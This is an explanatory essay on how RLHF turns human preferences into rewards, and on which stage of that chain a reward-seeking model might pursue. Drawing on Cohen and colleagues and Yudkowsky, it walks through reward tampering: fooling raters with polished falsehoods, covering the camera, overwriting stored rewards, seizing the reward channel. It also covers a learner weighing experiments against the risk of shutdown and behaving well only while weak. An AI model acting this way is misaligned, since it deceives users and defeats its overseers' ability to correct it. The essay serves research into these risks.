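# Where a Model Trained on Human Feedback Takes Its Reward to Come From

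## From a human preference to a stored number: how the training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where good work is easier to recognize than to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to language models, first for summarizing text and later for following instructions, and trained ChatGPT with a close variant of the instruction-following method. Most leading chatbots since then have been trained with some version of RLHF.

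Training turns what a person wants into a number over several steps, then uses that number to change the model. A model that had learned to pursue its reward might be pursuing the person's satisfaction, the number, or something produced at a step in between, and for most of training all of these require the same behavior. The possibilities are easiest to see by following a single judgment through the steps.

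### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It chooses what to do using a rule called a policy, and it receives a reward, a number that grades what it did. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thermostat as its first example. The thermostat can switch a heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the training algorithm raises the probability of choices that led to more reward, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and leaves the heater off when it is warm.

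In a language model the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until it produces a token that ends the answer. The actions that share one reward make up an episode, which for a chatbot is usually one whole answer to one prompt. After each reward, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens of well-scored answers become more probable and those of badly scored answers less probable, a step called the weight update. In the standard setup, the reward affects the network only through this update and is never given to it as an input.

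An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for a good poem. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. Most readers will have a favorite, but no answer key settles which is better, as one would for a question about who is president. Christiano and colleagues started from a similar difficulty, how to write a reward for a robot that scrambles an egg. Asking people to score every attempt would take far too much of their time, because the learner may need thousands of hours of practice. So they trained a second network to predict which behavior a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions, and they could teach a simulated robot a backflip with about an hour of their time.

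### Two answers and a rater

Suppose a user pastes in a long article and asks for an accurate summary. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The developers have already trained a model to write competent summaries by imitating examples written by people. They sample two answers from it, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Answer A is plain and correct, while answer B is polished but contains one false claim.

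Both answers go to a rater, who is usually not the user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They asked the contractors to infer what the prompt's author wanted from the prompt alone, and acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. In the example, the rater skims the article, misses the false claim, and thinks B is the better summary.

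The rater then presses a button, and the software records the label "B is better than A." The label doesn't show whether the rater hesitated or liked only B's opening. The interface also limits what a rater can express. Christiano and colleagues let people choose one of two video clips, call a tie, or declare the pair impossible to compare. They stored ties as an even split and left out the incomparable pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at once, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

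### Fitting the reward model

The labels serve to train the reward model, the network that will later do the scoring. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of a choice of token. What connects that number to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. The predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

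P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Suppose the fitted reward model scores B at 1.4 and A at 0.9. The gap is 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62, that a rater will choose B.

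Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each labeled pair, the training program computes a loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With B preferred and a predicted probability of 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. If the scores had been reversed, the predicted probability would have been 0.38 and the loss about 0.97, so the program would have made a larger adjustment to raise B's score above A's. The program repeats this over a large set of comparisons, which for InstructGPT came from some 33,000 prompts. If raters chose the polished answer in 62 out of 100 pairs like this one, the average loss would be lowest with a gap of about 0.49 between the scores, close to the 0.5 in the example.

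Whether B's claim is true affects the score only through the raters' labels. A rater who had caught the error would have shifted the scores in A's favor, and enough such raters would have produced a reward model that gives lower scores to false claims of that kind, provided the network could detect them.

The scores also have no natural zero. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Developers therefore set the zero by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the summaries written by the original posters on Reddit averaged 0. On that scale, a score of 1.4 for B means the reward model predicts that raters will prefer B to a human-written summary scored at 0 about 80% of the time.

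It is also a forecast about fallible raters. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry formula can also describe a noisy judge who chooses the higher-scoring answer more reliably as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The noise is considerable in practice. In the summarization project, the hired raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters whose labels they had learned from, and about 70% of those made by held-out groups of raters.

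### Scoring, penalty and update

The developers then begin reinforcement learning with a new pool of prompts. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. Suppose the user's article comes up in this pool and the policy writes B again. The reward model outputs 1.4.

That is not yet the number that trains the policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

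R = r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here y is the answer, r(y) is its score, π(y) is the probability that the current policy writes it, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalized. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If training has already made B twenty times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3. The program then stores 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1.

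Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise collapse into one way of answering. It also keeps the answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since scores for very unfamiliar text may poorly predict what raters would think of it.

The value 1.1 is stored with the record of the episode until the training algorithm uses it. Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which first computes quantities called returns and advantages from the stored rewards. If the policy had written A with no drift, the stored number would have been 0.9. The penalty has only narrowed B's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, so other things being equal, the updates still favor polished summaries over plain ones. The user had asked for accuracy, and training has moved the model slightly away from it even though no component malfunctioned.

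Still, the method often works. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, which is the same size but did not have this training. The trained models also made up fewer facts when summarizing. In most comparisons the better answer also looks better, so raters choose it, the reward model scores it higher, and training makes answers like it more likely.

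### Five stages and two causal chains

The example has passed through five places where one could say that the reward came from. Call them stages.

| Stage | In the summary example |
|---|---|
| Actual preference | The user wants an accurate summary, and so would choose A |
| Rater's judgment | The rater thinks B is better |
| Press or label | The database entry reads "B is better than A" |
| Reward model's output | 1.4 for B, 0.9 for A |
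| Stored number | 1.1 for B |

In this table, upstream means toward the top, which is what the human wants, and downstream means toward the bottom, which is the number that drives the weight update. In the example, the break comes early, between the user's preference and the rater's judgment, and everything downstream of it favors B.

Training consists of two causal chains that take place at different times. A single answer seldom goes through every step from a person's wish to a number, although the table may suggest that each one does.

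The first chain runs from preferences to judgments to labels and ends in the weights of the reward model. The second starts later, with a new answer from the policy, and runs through the reward model's output and the drift penalty to the stored number, then ends in the weights of the policy. Usually nobody reads the new answer. The InstructGPT team describes the 31,000 prompts it used for reinforcement learning as coming "without any human labels", and Kaufmann and colleagues consider it characteristic of the method that the human need not be continuously present. The raters influence the second chain only through the labels that were used earlier to train the reward model.

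For a typical answer in reinforcement learning, two of the five stages don't happen, because no rater judges the answer or presses a button. Instead, the reward model estimates what a rater would have thought and pressed. This matters for any claim that a model pursues "the human's approval" or "the button", because most of the rewards that shaped it came from a network that had learned from presses on other answers, often written by a different version of the model.

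The separation is incomplete because developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the updated policy's answers, refitting the reward model and resuming training. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, sending people new clips while the reward model and the policy were still learning. Stiennon and colleagues worked in large batches, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. When developers do repeat the process, an answer may reach a rater and change the reward model that scores later answers, but its own reward still comes from the current reward model.

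Real pipelines also vary in which stages they include. Some methods train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Large companies now combine human feedback with other signals, including automated graders that apply a written rubric or run tests. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT, mentions reward signals "from a variety of sources". The five stages describe the classic method, and a given model may have gone through some of them rarely or not at all.

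### What makes a model a reward-seeker

Training a model with reward does not by itself produce a model that pursues reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that picks up trash. The robot might contain a reflex-like circuit that makes it grab trash that appears near the center of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training will strengthen this circuit, even though the circuit involves no concept of reward or training. A reward-seeking robot would also grab the trash, but it would do so because it expected grabbing to lead to high reward.

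Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs, and conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward through habits that happened to score well, rather than by choosing actions for their score, does not qualify.

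Training in the summary example could produce either kind of model. One writes smooth prose because training strengthened that habit, and it would keep doing so if the scoring changed tomorrow. The other has learned, from its training data or from experience, that something will score the summary and that polished prose tends to score well. If it learned that a new grader checks every claim against the article, it would start checking claims. The two models may write identical summaries as long as the old grader stays in place.

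The definition is deliberately broad. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker whether it values the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the setting, so a model might think about graders while solving programming tasks but not while chatting. The time frame can also vary. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as one that wants high reward on the current episode, and distinguishes it from related types that would pursue, for example, strong reinforcement of each individual action.

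"The score" could refer to any of several parts of the training process. Højmark and colleagues distinguish only the grader from the developers or users, which is enough for their measurement. But a model that chooses its actions for the sake of reward must have some notion, explicit or not, of which part the reward is. If it takes reward to be the user's actual satisfaction, it writes summary A. If it takes reward to be the rater's judgment, it writes B, and in general whatever a hurried reader would accept. A model that took reward to be the rater's button press would have reason to get the button pressed by any means within its reach. One that pursued the reward model's output would look for text that the network scores highly, whether or not a person would like it. A model that pursued the stored number might change that number directly, without changing the summary, if it had access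 to the computer that holds it.

Only the reward-seeker that pursues the user's actual preference does what the user wanted. The others' behavior ranges from a mild tendency to flatter to interference with the training process. In ordinary training, when the best summary also gets the best rating and the highest score, a developer could not tell the reward-seekers apart by reading their summaries. It remains open which stage a reward-seeker would pursue and what it would do once the stages diverged.

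## Why past rewards cannot show which stage they came from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a reward-seeking learner cannot work out from past rewards where its reward comes from. Even thousands of scored summaries would not show whether the scores followed the user's satisfaction, the rater's opinion or a number in memory, because past rewards fit all of these stages equally well while the stages agree. A learner that needs to know which stage matters therefore has a reason to make them disagree.

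### The box and the camera

The argument starts with a thought experiment that leaves out human raters and their mistakes. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. Developers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the learner receives the result as its reward.

Cohen lays out the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Once the learner has some experience, it can explain its rewards in at least two ways. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. A learner that accepts the distal hypothesis should improve the world, since nothing else changes the number on the box. A learner that accepts the proximal hypothesis should put a 1 in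 front of the lens, for example by writing it on a card. So far nothing has come between the box and the lens, so both hypotheses match every reward on record. The reward might also equal the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the digits, or the value in a particular memory cell.

Because the box is never wrong, a better description of the goal wouldn't help. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that developers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. However well they choose, some physical device has to carry the reward to the learner, and the learner may be able to interfere with the device.

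All this depends on the learner forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced learner will form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is a learner that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game, test its guesses, and use what it found in the remaining plays. He accepts that training could produce a good policy for a narrow task without such reasoning. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects more broadly that reward need not become a model's goal at all. But a learner that does have reward as a goal needs some hypothesis about its source.

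### Equal likelihoods

Two hypotheses are enough for the box and the camera, but human feedback offers five. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that reward comes from the user's actual preference, H₂ from the rater's judgment, H₃ from the press or label, H₄ from the reward model's output and H₅ from the stored number. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after the learner has seen some data D:

P(Hₖ | D) = P(D | Hₖ) × P(Hₖ) / Σⱼ P(D | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)

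P(Hₖ) is the prior, the hypothesis's probability before seeing the data, and P(D | Hₖ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis comes with a rule for turning its stage into a number. The rule includes any routine adjustments later in the chain, such as the drift penalty, so that they don't count as disagreements between stages.

Now suppose the chain has been intact throughout. In every episode, all five hypotheses then predict the reward that actually arrived, and all five assign the data the same likelihood, L. It cancels:

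P(Hₖ | D) = L × P(Hₖ) / (L × Σⱼ P(Hⱼ)) = P(Hₖ)

The last step holds because the five priors add up to 1. The posterior equals the prior, however many episodes the learner has seen. If the learner began with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the five stages, it still has those probabilities at the end of training.

A single break between stages changes this. Suppose a software fault records "A is better" although the rater chose B. The preference and the judgment favor B, but the label and everything downstream favor A. The reward comes from the downstream end, so it favors A. H₁ and H₂ predicted that it would favor B, so their likelihood falls to zero. The other three hypotheses predicted correctly, and their probabilities rise from 0.1 each to one third each, so that they sum to 1. In general, a break between two stages refutes every hypothesis upstream of it and leaves the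 relative probabilities of those downstream unchanged.

Evidence of this kind can therefore only move a learner toward later stages. No break can refute H₅, because the reward that enters the weight update is by definition the stored number. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make the same point in their abstract, writing that "no observation can refute" an agent's belief that the sending of the reward was what satisfied its operators.

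Realistic hypotheses allow for some error, so an episode where they predict different rewards shifts the odds between them without ruling either out. Suppose a learner gives odds of 9 to 1 that reward follows the user's preference rather than the rater's judgment, and that both hypotheses allow a 5% chance of a wrong reward in any episode. When the rater judges correctly, both hypotheses predict the reward equally well and the odds don't change. When a false claim fools the rater and earns a high reward, the preference hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.05 and the judgment hypothesis 0.95, which divides the odds by 19. After two such episodes, the odds are about 40 to 1 against the user's preference. Ordinary rating mistakes can therefore serve as unplanned experiments, provided the learner recognizes them. If the learner also believes the false claim, it will treat the reward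 as correct and leave the odds unchanged.

### When the learner never sees its reward

Cohen's learner observes its rewards and keeps a tally. A language model in standard RLHF does neither, because the reward only adjusts its weights, but a version of the argument still applies to it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if, for every distribution of situations in training, both objectives have the same set of optimal policies. It proves that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for a different goal. An intact chain is ambiguous in this sense, so training never corrects a policy for pursuing the stored number instead of the user's satisfaction. The counterpart of the prior is the tendency of the network and the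 training algorithm to arrive at one policy rather than the other.

Many kinds of goal misgeneralization have an obvious remedy, which is to train the model in situations where the true goal and its stand-in differ. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Developers can prevent this by moving the coin around during training and rewarding the agent only for collecting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find and train on levels that separate the true goal from its stand-in, which it calls "distinguishing" levels. The method assumes that the reward in those levels reliably favors the true goal.

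That assumption fails for the stages of a reward. We can tell the stages apart only when they disagree, as when the box and the camera differ, or the user and the rater, and in all these situations the reward follows the later stage. If developers trained on more of them without changing how the reward arrives, they would teach the model the goal they wanted to rule out.

### One cut at a time

Breaks could also help a developer who wants to know which stage a finished model already pursues. The table shows what a model pursuing each stage would do in the article summary example if one link failed while the others worked. It assumes that the model knows about the failure and can exploit it, and that an accurate summary would otherwise get the best result at every stage.

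| Stage the model pursues | A polished falsehood fools the rater | The button can register a press without the rater | The reward model overrates a stock phrase | The model can overwrite the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | Accurate summary | Accurate summary | Accurate summary | Accurate summary |
| Rater's judgment | Polished falsehood | Accurate summary | Accurate summary | Accurate summary |
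| Press or label | Polished falsehood | Triggers the press | Accurate summary | Accurate summary |
| Reward model's output | Polished falsehood | Triggers the press | Adds the phrase | Accurate summary |
| Stored number | Polished falsehood | Triggers the press | Adds the phrase | Overwrites the number |

The table treats the chain as if each stage fed directly into the next. In classic RLHF, a false press would affect the model's reward only later, after the developers had refitted the reward model on it.

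A model exploits a cut only if the cut lies upstream of the stage it pursues. Each column therefore divides the models into two groups, and no single cut can distinguish all five. For example, a model that doesn't overwrite its stored number when given the chance might still flatter its raters. A developer who starts with the button needs at most three cuts to identify the stage a model pursues. If the model leaves the button alone, the developer can use a polished falsehood to test whether it pursues the rater's judgment or the user's preference. If the model triggers the press, the developer tests the stock phrase next and, if the model uses it, then tests access to the stored number. Training would have to be switched off during the tests, since any reward earned through a cut would strengthen the behavior.

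### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, had earlier drawn up much the same list of breaks. In his example, from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the developers want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. A human observer watches the plate and presses a button on seeing an apricot, and the press reaches the AI as a reward. The arrangement works until the AI can do one of four things:

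- make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer;
- take control of the physical button;
- change what its own input registers when someone presses the button;
- take control of the input channel that carries the reward.

The fake apricot makes the observer's judgment differ from what the developers want, and control of the button makes the press differ from that judgment. The other two mismatches occur between the press and the number that arrives, where RLHF has a reward model and a stored number.

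Yudkowsky also sketches a toy model of how these breaks can stay hidden throughout training. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. At first, the developers limit the AI's actions to a narrow range, for instance by clipping each output to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, Eₘ₊₁ to Eₙ always stay at zero, and as long as they do, the reward R equals E₁. Later the developers allow a wider range, which lets the AI change the other variables. Some of their values produce reward without an apricot, and are easier to reach than supplying one. Yudkowsky expects that with current methods the AI would first learn to supply apricots and then switch to the easier source of reward. Nobody could have predicted the switch from the early data alone, because the variables that distinguish supplying apricots from getting reward were always zero.

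In this model, a link breaks because the AI becomes able to do more, not because someone cuts it. *Superintelligent Agents* illustrates this with a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish. An AI that has never had the chance to tamper with its reward might look back on its training and notice that every success had one thing in common, a high value written to a memory location. The paper calls this the uniquely correct way to generalize. That is too strong on the likelihoods alone, because a record without breaks supports the memory location no more than it supports the apricot. The claim does hold in the narrower sense that the memory-location hypothesis would survive every test if the AI ever ran them.

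### Cows, retinas and magnets

Cohen takes the words "distal" and "proximal" from a problem in the philosophy of mind. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates it with a cow that causes a pattern on the retina, which in turn causes activity in the brain. The problem is to explain why that activity is about the cow, which is distal, and not about the cow-shaped pattern on the retina, which is proximal. A theory on which a thought is about whatever reliably causes it can't explain this, because the cow and the pattern both reliably cause the thought.

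Evolution does not obviously settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. The magnets have either wrongly indicated that there is no oxygen above or correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favored indicating both, since the magnets led the bacteria to safe sediment by following the field. Training on an intact chain likewise favors both satisfying the user and raising the stored number, because whatever improves the user's satisfaction also raises the number.

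Dretske answered that a creature with many ways of detecting the same distant thing can represent the thing itself. Garson, who defends this answer, imagines a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound and can learn new signs, such as a smell. No fixed list of sensations covers everything that might set off its snake alarm, so the alarm must be about the snake. Barry Loewer objected that the rat stops learning when it dies, so the list is complete at that point.

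For developers, Dretske's answer suggests sending the reward through many different channels, with several cameras and a changing group of raters. A proximal hypothesis would then need a growing list ("the number on this camera, or that one, or the third rater's opinion"), which would make it less plausible to a learner that prefers simple explanations. This could make the learner less likely to settle on a particular camera or rater. But every channel ends in the same stored number, and a hypothesis about that number needs no list, so variety gives no protection at this last stage.

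The analogy also has a limit that matters for what follows. A bacterium can't investigate what its magnets track. A capable learner could.

### What a test is worth

Cohen and Hutter describe the obvious experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). The learner puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the distal hypothesis is false.

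The conclusion that an advanced learner would do this requires three more assumptions. The learner must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information. It must not have an overwhelming prior bias against the proximal hypothesis. And it must give up little reward by running the experiment. A small calculation shows how these assumptions fit together.

Suppose the learner does good work and the box shows 0.8 at every step. It gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p of 0.1. If that hypothesis is true, a card reading "1" would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1, a gain g of 0.2 per step. It has N = 1,000 steps ahead of it. Without a test it would carry on as before, because abandoning its work for an untested card would be a bad bet. If the world then declined until the box showed 0.3, the expected change would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000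 = −430. With a test, it switches only if the card works. The test is therefore worth at most

p × g × N = 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20

units of reward. "At most" because the test may take time or go wrong. Even so, the learner could give up 25 steps of ordinary work at 0.8 each before the test stopped paying for itself.

With other numbers, a learner would not run the test. Cohen gives the case of a learner that maximizes only its next five rewards, where one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other. With the same gain per step, the test is then worth about a billionth of a unit. Even with p back at 0.1, the test is worth only 0.1 over five steps, less than a single step of lost work. This is why Cohen sees some safety in what he calls myopic learners, which maximize only near-term rewards.

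The learner would also lose about 800 units of future reward if the operators found the card and shut it down, so the test would be a bad idea if the chance of this were above 2.5%. Cohen still considers it very likely that there are tests that sacrifice little reward, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find one. How safe the test would be depends on how closely people are watching, which his argument doesn't specify.

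If the test succeeds, the learner could go on to test whether the reward comes from the camera or from the wire behind it, and so on down to the memory cell. But the value of each further test depends on how much there is left to gain. With a secure card in front of the lens, the learner already receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so g is zero. Cohen makes a similar point when his interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just alter its own code. An agent that is almost sure of maximal reward has little reason to try something new that might break it. The argument gives a reason to expect a capable learner to abandon the box, but it doesn't show that the learner will end up pursuing the stored number.

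### From the card to control of the channel

A card in front of the camera can fall over, or people can take it away. Cohen and colleagues conclude from this, and from two final assumptions, that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. They assume that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably gain lasting control over the process that supplies its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest where winning is possible. They argue that the agent would never finish protecting the camera, because more energy could always reduce some remaining risk, whether from asteroids or from people who want to interfere.

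These two assumptions affect how much damage a proximal learner could do and what an observer would see, but which stage it pursues depends only on the earlier assumptions. Cohen doubts that a learner too weak to take over would misbehave in smaller ways, because people would shut it down for anything that looked bad and it would lose its future reward. If that is right, a far-sighted learner that already accepted the proximal hypothesis might work diligently for as long as it remained weak, so its good behavior would be no evidence that it cared about the box.

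### A chess player

Cohen says the assumption about prior plausibility fails for some learners, such as a program that only plays chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a short hypothesis. The rival hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a process inside the computer that can record a win that didn't happen. If the learner halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, and the rival needs 30 more bits, the rival starts about a billion times less likely. In the calculation above, a test would then be worth about two ten-millionths of a unit. The program would also struggle to run a test, because it can only move pieces.

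Unlike the chess program, a learner that works in the wider world already needs to understand computers, cameras and the people who use them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it has to represent. A chatbot seems closer to this case, because the text it learns from includes descriptions of raters and reward models. That makes the hypothesis easy to state, but we can't tell from this how strongly training favors it.

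### Marking false rewards

One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that, during training, the developers could hold a piece of paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the learner that these rewards don't count. Cohen answers that they would need a signal to tell it this, such as a button that means "this reward is false." The proximal hypothesis can then become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button." This version fits the marked episodes as well as the distal hypothesis does, so the likelihoods are equal again.

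The marking does make the proximal hypothesis longer, and Cohen would like research on whether developers could complicate it enough that a learner would dismiss it from the start. The number of marked examples probably matters less than their variety, because a thousand examples marked with the same button add only one clause to the proximal hypothesis, just as ten would.

Arbital's page contains an earlier version of the idea. The developers widen the AI's range of action step by step, using a signal Q to tell it each time it has found a fake way of getting reward. They then switch Q off and widen the range further, hoping that the AI has learned to pursue apricots in general. Yudkowsky thought this worth trying but suspected that it might teach the AI only not to interfere with its own reward. Such an AI might not keep working for real apricots if somebody else began to tamper with the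 button. A capable enough AI will also eventually be able to interfere with Q.

Another approach is to let the learner find out about a situation from outside it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), a robot whose reward may be corrupted while it is in the shower can ask a person in the kitchen what showering is really worth. This helps if the answer it gets in the kitchen is uncorrupted. But that answer also reaches the robot through some channel, and the paper constructs a case in which two hypotheses about what is valuable and what is corrupt predict the same observations.

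### A learner that never experiments

The assumption about rational planning can also fail, as it does for a learner Cohen has designed. The learner keeps many models of the world that fit its past observations reasonably well, and it judges each course of action by the most pessimistic of them. For something it has never tried, such as holding up a card, at least one model will usually predict a poor result, so the learner sticks to what it has tried before. Cohen believes such an agent could be safe, but he doesn't expect ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce one by accident.

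Other learners can't experiment because their rewards have stopped. A chatbot whose developers stop updating its weights after release is in roughly this position. If it pursues reward, it can't find out which hypothesis is right, and it isn't obvious how it should act while uncertain.

One natural policy is to act on the average of the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. With the earlier numbers, good work has an expected value of 0.8 per step without the card and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 with it. The learner would put up the card without ever learning whether it made a difference, and would also keep improving the world. Because the card adds only 0.02 per step in expectation, the learner would leave it down if it interfered with the work enough to lower the number on the box by more than about 0.022.

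## What the human wants and what the rater judges

The hypothesis that reward comes from the user's actual preference is the least definite of the five. A label is an entry in a database and a stored number is a value in memory, but "what the user wants" can refer to several things, which can conflict. The rater's judgment is easier to define: it is an estimate of how well an answer serves the user's preference, based on what the rater can see and believes.

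### Whose preference, and what for

Collections of human feedback differ in whose preferences they record. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. Only Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers, records the preferences of the people who asked the questions. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment, designed to study how values differ, collects choices from annotators in five countries.

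People also want different things at different times. Someone who writes a business plan may enjoy praise for it today and wish a year later that someone had pointed out the flaw. A rating that takes a few seconds captures only the first reaction. OpenAI partly blamed such short-term signals for an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

A choice can also leave unclear whether a person wants something as an end or as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice doesn't show which. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook more vegetables, and in the second it would look for a healthier ice cream.

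The same confusion can enter a reward model. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people compare two video clips by the reward earned within each clip. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, the reward model learns to reward promising positions as if the agent had already succeeded. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which an agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 200 and a full round takes 100 steps. Completing rounds earns (200 − 1) / 100 = 1.99 per step. If the reward model gives the intermediate state a score of 10 because people like to see the agent get there, completing rounds scores (200 + 10) / 100 = 2.1 per step, but staying in the intermediate state scores 10 per step. The agent therefore stays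 there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to a cure. Their theorem covers only the simple example, which needs a valuable goal that the agent can rarely reach and an easy, repeatable step toward it. A chatbot that gives one answer per episode has no intermediate step to linger at, so the problem matters more for agents that work on long tasks. No one in these examples misjudged what the agent did, but developers could still predict people's choices perfectly and be wrong about what those people wanted.

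### The judgment as an estimate

Even when the preference is clear, a rater can only estimate how well an answer satisfies it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this with two sums over the features a person cares about, such as accuracy and polish. In simplified notation:

V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

J(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ(o)

V is the true value of x, which is everything the AI did. The weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how far that feature is really present. J is the rater's judgment, o is what the rater observes, and bᵢ(o) is how far the rater believes the feature is present. The error is the difference between the two:

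J(o) − V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ (bᵢ(o) − fᵢ(x))

A belief bᵢ can differ from the fact fᵢ for two reasons. The observation may leave out something that matters, as when a rater judges a summary without seeing the article. Or the rater may see everything and still believe something false, as when they read a full mathematical proof and miss the mistake in it.

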